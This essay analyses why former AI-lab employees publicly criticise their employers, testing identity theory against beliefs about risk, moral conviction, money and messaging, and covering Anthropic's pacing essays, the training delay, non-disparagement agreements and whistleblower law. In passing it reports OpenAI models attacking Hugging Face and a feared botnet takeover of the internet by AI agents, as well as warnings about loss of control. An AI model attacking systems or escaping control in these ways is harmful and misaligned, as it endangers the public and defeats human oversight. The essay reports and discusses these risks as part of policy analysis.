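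These people did different things after leaving. Leike joined another lab, Sutskever started one, and Sharma turned to something unrelated. Kokotajlo and Adler took up work where being a former insider helped, and both have remained critics for close to two years or more. Benton, Chughtai and Coxon left too recently to compare. With so few cases, one can't tell whether the next job shapes people's criticism or they choose a job that suits the criticism they already want to make.

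### Whether critics only talk

The NRA survey suggested that people who disidentify with an organization talk about it but don't act. Forlini (2026) similarly complained that Coxon didn't explain in his post what people should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, because he did mention a temporary ban in the thread, and he told TIME that leading labs should at least agree not to speed up the process by which AI systems help build their successors. But a worried reader couldn't do either of these things.

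The leavers have also acted on their concerns. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth and founded an organization. He and Adler went to court. Benton and Chughtai took jobs at nonprofits that work on the problem they had warned about. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, joined a protest, and was due to testify before the New York City Council on October 5. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker invited him as lawmakers considered a package of AI bills.

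Testimony, open letters and forecasts are also kinds of talk. In Bhattacharya and Elsbach's survey, a speech at a hearing would have counted as speaking publicly, and the new jobs might have counted as joining a group. The sacrifices are harder to classify, because the survey had no question about anything like giving up shares. They also vary. Coxon gave up a possible gain from one employer but still holds shares in the other, OpenAI, which is one of the two companies he accused. Mills notes that earlier leavers, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably already had their shares.

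Even on a strict definition of action, these people do not fit the survey's pattern, but they do not refute it either, because they became known by doing something visible. A researcher who left a lab in disgust, complained to friends and took a job at a bank would fit the pattern, but nobody would have written about them. The survey began with a random sample of households, and no one has a random sample of former lab employees.

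Job opportunities probably explain part of the difference. Unlike most opponents of the NRA, former lab employees already know people at organizations they could join, such as METR or the AI Futures Project, and have skills that such organizations want to pay for.

Hostility toward the old company explains less. Benton and Chughtai said little or nothing against their own employers, yet both moved to organizations that work on AI safety. In the survey, people who identified with an organization acted more than those who defined themselves against one. The leavers may fit this finding well if their actions express an attachment to the safety community, which gives them causes to join as well as companies to oppose. Coxon is the hardest to explain this way because he had spent three years making models more capable and had no public record of belonging to that community, although he may well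 have had friends in it.

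## Other explanations, and what the public record leaves out

Fear of a catastrophe could be enough to explain why people who leave a lab criticize it, as Hirschman's account suggests. Identification and disidentification are worth adding to the explanation only if they predict something about these critics that their beliefs, morals, finances and publicity plans do not.

### Explanations that don't need identity

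The simplest alternative is that leavers and stayers disagree about risk. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed with much the same fear, so estimates of the danger alone can't explain who leaves. If Stanciuc is right, the two disagreed about what would happen if one lab stopped. Commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and about 60 percent when a rival does.

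That argument assumes the rivals would carry on. Suppose instead that Anthropic's stopping had a chance q of getting everyone to slow down, and that a general slowdown would go well 95 percent of the time. The chance of a good outcome after stopping would be 0.95q + 0.60(1 − q), which beats 80 percent only if q is above about 57 percent. If Anthropic's own chance of success were 65 percent instead of 80, q would only need to exceed about 14 percent. Two colleagues with the same fear could therefore make opposite decisions about resigning because they differ somewhat about how much safer their company is than its rivals.

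Identity could still affect the numbers. People want a group they identify with to compare well with others, so an employee who identifies with a lab may overestimate how much safer it is than other labs, and one who disidentifies may underestimate it. In this example, the decision depends heavily on that estimate. Identity may therefore have played a part even when someone argues entirely in probabilities.

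Moral conviction is a separate explanation. Some people refuse to help impose a grave risk on others even if refusing changes nothing, so they could accept RogerDearnaley's figures and still resign.

Money and career explain staying better than they explain Coxon's resignation. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though a critic can still gain an audience or a job. If worried staff stay at Anthropic because of their shares, resignations should rise once employees are free to sell those shares, which began trading in November 2026.

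The last alternative is deliberate public messaging. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that Anthropic already has a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'", and finds the timing of its chief executive's call for a slowdown suspicious. The call came days after Coxon's resignation and a company report on misuse of its models. Messaging could explain some of what executives say, but a company that wants to look responsible gains little when a departing employee calls it irresponsible. The timing is also weak evidence, because people plan sincere announcements too.

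### Predictions that separate them

The table shows how a leaver's criticism should behave under four of these explanations.

| Explanation | After the company fixes what the critic complained about | When other companies do the same thing | On unrelated matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disidentification | Criticism continues on new grounds | The critic is harsher on the former employer | Criticism spreads to them |
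| Beliefs about risk | The critic drops that complaint | The critic treats them alike | No change |
| Moral conviction | Criticism continues until the company stops the work the critic thinks wrong | The critic treats them alike | No change |
| Money and career | Criticism depends on who pays the critic | The critic is milder on current employers and funders | Criticism follows the audience |

Criticism that continues after a company changes course could reflect either disidentification or moral conviction. How the critic treats other companies helps distinguish the two. Someone who thinks it's wrong for any private company to build superintelligence should object to all the frontier labs, including ones they never worked for.

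Even this test fails if someone defines themselves by opposition to the whole industry. Such a critic would treat every lab equally harshly and so look much like a person with consistent beliefs. We could tell the two apart only when a lab did something the critic had asked for.

Ambivalent identification should instead make a critic's tone depend on the audience. People who still feel that a company's reputation is partly their own might attack its decisions among colleagues but defend the company when a stranger attacks those decisions. Public statements rarely show this difference, because nearly all of them address strangers.

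### Amodei's essays and the training delay

Anthropic changed course twice in the autumn of 2026, which allows a rough test. On September 12, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI progress had been speeding up since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

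Amodei proposed three steps: employee-like access for outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

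On November 30 Amodei published a sequel. Its main news, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

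In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He believed it was possible to build AI safely and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

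### How critics responded

Coxon called the September essay great, as we would expect if his criticism came from sincere belief and he saw the company moving toward his position. He protested outside Anthropic on November 19, when people outside the company probably did not yet know about the training delay, so the protest is not evidence that he ignored that concession. Anthropic's current and former safety staff do not appear to have published detailed responses to the delay in its first few days.

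The nearest thing to a leaver's response came from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) speaks for the group, but Eli Lifland, who wrote it, is not a critic who left a lab. The group commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts and supports his proposals for risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, but it also has serious disagreements with him. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

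The group's model predicted that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The group was more impressed by another Anthropic commitment, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The group's model predicted that keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

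The group's criticisms seem to reflect what its members believe. A critic who only wanted to find fault could have cited the figure of two to three days and left out the more favorable one. The group also gave a reason for each disagreement, which a reader could dispute without knowing anything about the members. But Kokotajlo never worked at Anthropic, so the post can't show whether he singles out a former employer. His group's reaction to a similar step by OpenAI, where he did work, would be more informative.

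Critics who have never worked in the industry are a useful comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, responded to the same essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He strongly agreed that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not shield companies from liability. He rejected Anthropic's basic strategy, the "race to the top", in which a company leads by example and uses competition to spread good practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company encourages others to race by racing to stay in front.

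The AI Futures Project offered the same mixture of agreement and objection. If an outsider and a group founded by a former insider respond in much the same way, the founder's past isn't needed to explain the group's response.

Paul Christiano is an even clearer case of fear without hostility. He led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, and had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and could be made safe. But according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He gave that warning while announcing that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

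There is less evidence that criticism spreads to unrelated matters. Steven Adler's article about OpenAI's erotic chats disputed a claim about user safety, and safety had been his job there, so the subject was related to his work even though erotica has little to do with extinction. The former employees' court brief also addressed a related matter, OpenAI's mission.

These responses fit belief or moral conviction better than disidentification. The test is not strict, because few people took it and professional critics have reason to appear fair. It also covers only what people said, and identity may have more influence on whether someone speaks at all. Two people who left with the same views could differ in whether they speak because one cannot bear being associated with the company and the other hardly thinks about it. The public responses do not test that possibility.

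### When leaders share the fear and keep building

A worried researcher can more easily define themselves against executives who deny the danger than against a chief executive who describes it in the same terms. Coxon, as quoted by paddo, had written that executives "express fear privately" and choose milder words for the press. Five days after Coxon resigned, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Someone who distrusted executives because of that concealment then had less reason to do so.

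paddo argued on September 13 that Coxon and Amodei had never disagreed about the facts, only about who should be in control, and that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The second judgment now looks too harsh. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed its next model, though nobody outside the company can say how much either had to do with Coxon. The first judgment holds up better, since Amodei still wants companies to keep building.

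Agreement about the danger could bring a researcher closer to their leaders. If Sluss and Ashforth are right that employees come to identify with a company through a leader who seems to embody it, a chief executive who voices the researcher's fears should strengthen that researcher's identification with the company. Helping to carry out the delay could strengthen it further, as work on the oil spill response seems to have done at BP.

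It could also make the split worse, because a researcher may blame an executive more for knowingly proceeding despite a danger than for failing to understand it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticized an earlier version of this mismatch. Amodei thought powerful AI might be a year or two away, yet wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a fairly light transparency law. His November proposals answer much of that complaint, since they include mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. A researcher who objected to the mismatch should now be less critical, and one who is still as critical may have had a different objection.

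Leaders and departing staff have even agreed about the pressure inside the company. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to a Fortune article (2025, later updated). He presented this as a difficulty the company manages, whereas Sharma complained of similar pressure in a resignation letter.

A lab's safety reputation gives its staff something specific to feel betrayed about. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to name it to the companies they turned down so that those companies will copy it. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to a PBS interview carried by the Minnesota station TPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found his departure from Anthropic more striking because the company had made responsible development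 a core part of its identity. Recruits who choose a company for one practice may identify with the company more strongly while the practice lasts and have a clear reason to turn against it if the practice ends.

Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ceases to believe that safe AI is possible, but the company decides when it has reached that limit. A researcher who trusts the leadership can treat the promise as a reason to stay. One who doesn't will want to know what evidence would change Amodei's mind and who else would get to see it. Embedded evaluators could help ensure that others see that evidence.

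### Agreements that kept people quiet

The test above included only people who spoke, and for years some former employees had a financial reason not to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary.

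Within days OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and began releasing former employees from the promise. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Withdrawing the agreements freed people to speak, but the public record still lacks what they might have said in earlier years, when fewer people were paying attention and a warning could have influenced different decisions.

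The agreements also affected which critics the public heard. Anyone who criticized OpenAI before May 2024 had either refused to sign or risked breaking a contract, so the earliest critics were probably more determined, angrier or more financially secure than most people who left. Silence from that period is also hard to interpret, because a furious former employee who had signed would have been as quiet as a contented one.

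Anthropic had used such terms too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some of its severance agreements contained promises not to disparage the company. He said that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since June. These promises may explain a little of why people who left Anthropic so rarely criticized it before September 2026, but they can't explain much, because most people who resign don't receive severance.

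Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, and they may explain why resignation statements describe pressure, culture and fear but seldom name a project or a decision. Sharma may have given no examples because he had none in mind or because he was not free to describe them.

Unvested shares affect when people leave. An employee who decides in March that the company is dangerous may wait to resign until a block of shares vests in August, and then cite something that happened in July as the reason. Vested shares can also make former employees reluctant to offend the company, even without a written threat, because a private company largely controls when they may sell.

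### What whistleblower law protects

California's transparency law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026 and includes the main American protection written specifically for AI lab employees. It forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of the company's response.

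The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably would not, although other California laws protect any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. The protection also applies only to reports made to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, so it does not cover a post on X or an interview with a magazine.

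The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Neither law covers the most common complaint very well. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may have no violation or specific danger to report. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter objected to this gap, and SB 53 closes only part of it.

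Better protection could also reduce what reaches the public record. If safety researchers trust the confidential channels, more of them will report a problem without resigning or telling a journalist. A fall in public criticism could then mean that the labs had improved, that staff were afraid, or that staff were telling regulators what they used to tell journalists.

These limits also matter for judging the training delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to move to other work anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the delay as cover, someone would blow the whistle. This is reassuring only to the extent that a current employee would risk their job and shares over a scheduling decision that might break no law.

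### How many leavers say nothing

No lab appears to have published an exit survey or a count of safety staff who resigned over safety, so the best figures are indirect. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, estimated that departures had reduced the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence from about 30 to about 16. If he was roughly right, about 14 people had left, and fewer than half of them seem to have criticized OpenAI publicly.

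The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of new employees at Anthropic stay for two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. These figures cover all staff and don't measure retention among safety researchers separately. OpenAI's lower figure could reflect greater discontent, but it could also have other causes, such as more offers from rivals.

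Suppose that Anthropic employed an average of 3,000 people in 2026 and that a tenth of them left during the year. Sharma, Benton and Coxon, the three best-known people who left with a warning, would then be 1 percent of the 300 who left. The percentage among safety researchers must be higher, because they are a small part of the staff and two of the three were on safety teams. Nobody can say how much higher without knowing how many others left those teams.

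The majority who have said nothing publicly probably includes people who were satisfied, were bored, had signed agreements limiting what they could say, or wanted to work in the industry again. Some may have disidentified more thoroughly than any of the public critics. A researcher could learn more by listing everyone who worked on a lab's safety teams in a given year, finding out where each person went, and asking all of them the same confidential questions. The results would make it possible to estimate what share of safety researchers disidentified, which the public record doesn't allow.

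### Explaining critics away

A critic's motives do not settle whether the criticism is true. Several responses to the warnings of September 2026 quickly turned from the claim to the person making it. The Daily Wire answered Coxon by asking who gains from alarm about AI. In The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*, Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants to limit AI regulation, called the threats implausible and then said of the people who describe them, "In other words, they're nuts." Evidence could support or refute his claim that the threats are implausible, but the insult is not evidence for it.

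Calling a former employee "disidentified" could serve the same purpose in more respectable language. The label sounds like a finding, but it can be made to fit anything they do. Continued criticism of the lab can be read as hostility, and praise as lingering attachment. Used this way, the label can't be used to predict what they will do, and it could harm their chances of being hired or believed.

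Motives matter when a claim rests on one person's word. If a former employee says executives are more frightened in private than in public, outsiders can't check this, and it is reasonable to ask whether that person has a grudge or something to sell. But Coxon's claim that his colleagues feared extinction no longer depended on his word after Hubinger, who had good reason to protect the company, confirmed it. For claims about what AI systems can do, test results and incident reports are better evidence than anyone's attitude to a former employer.

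Loyal employees deserve the same treatment. Their judgment isn't worthless just because they own shares or have come to see themselves as Anthropic people. Hubinger's belief that the company is trying its best may come partly from identification, and it may also be correct. Anyone who doubts it would learn more from what Anthropic does with the six weeks than from asking why he believes it.
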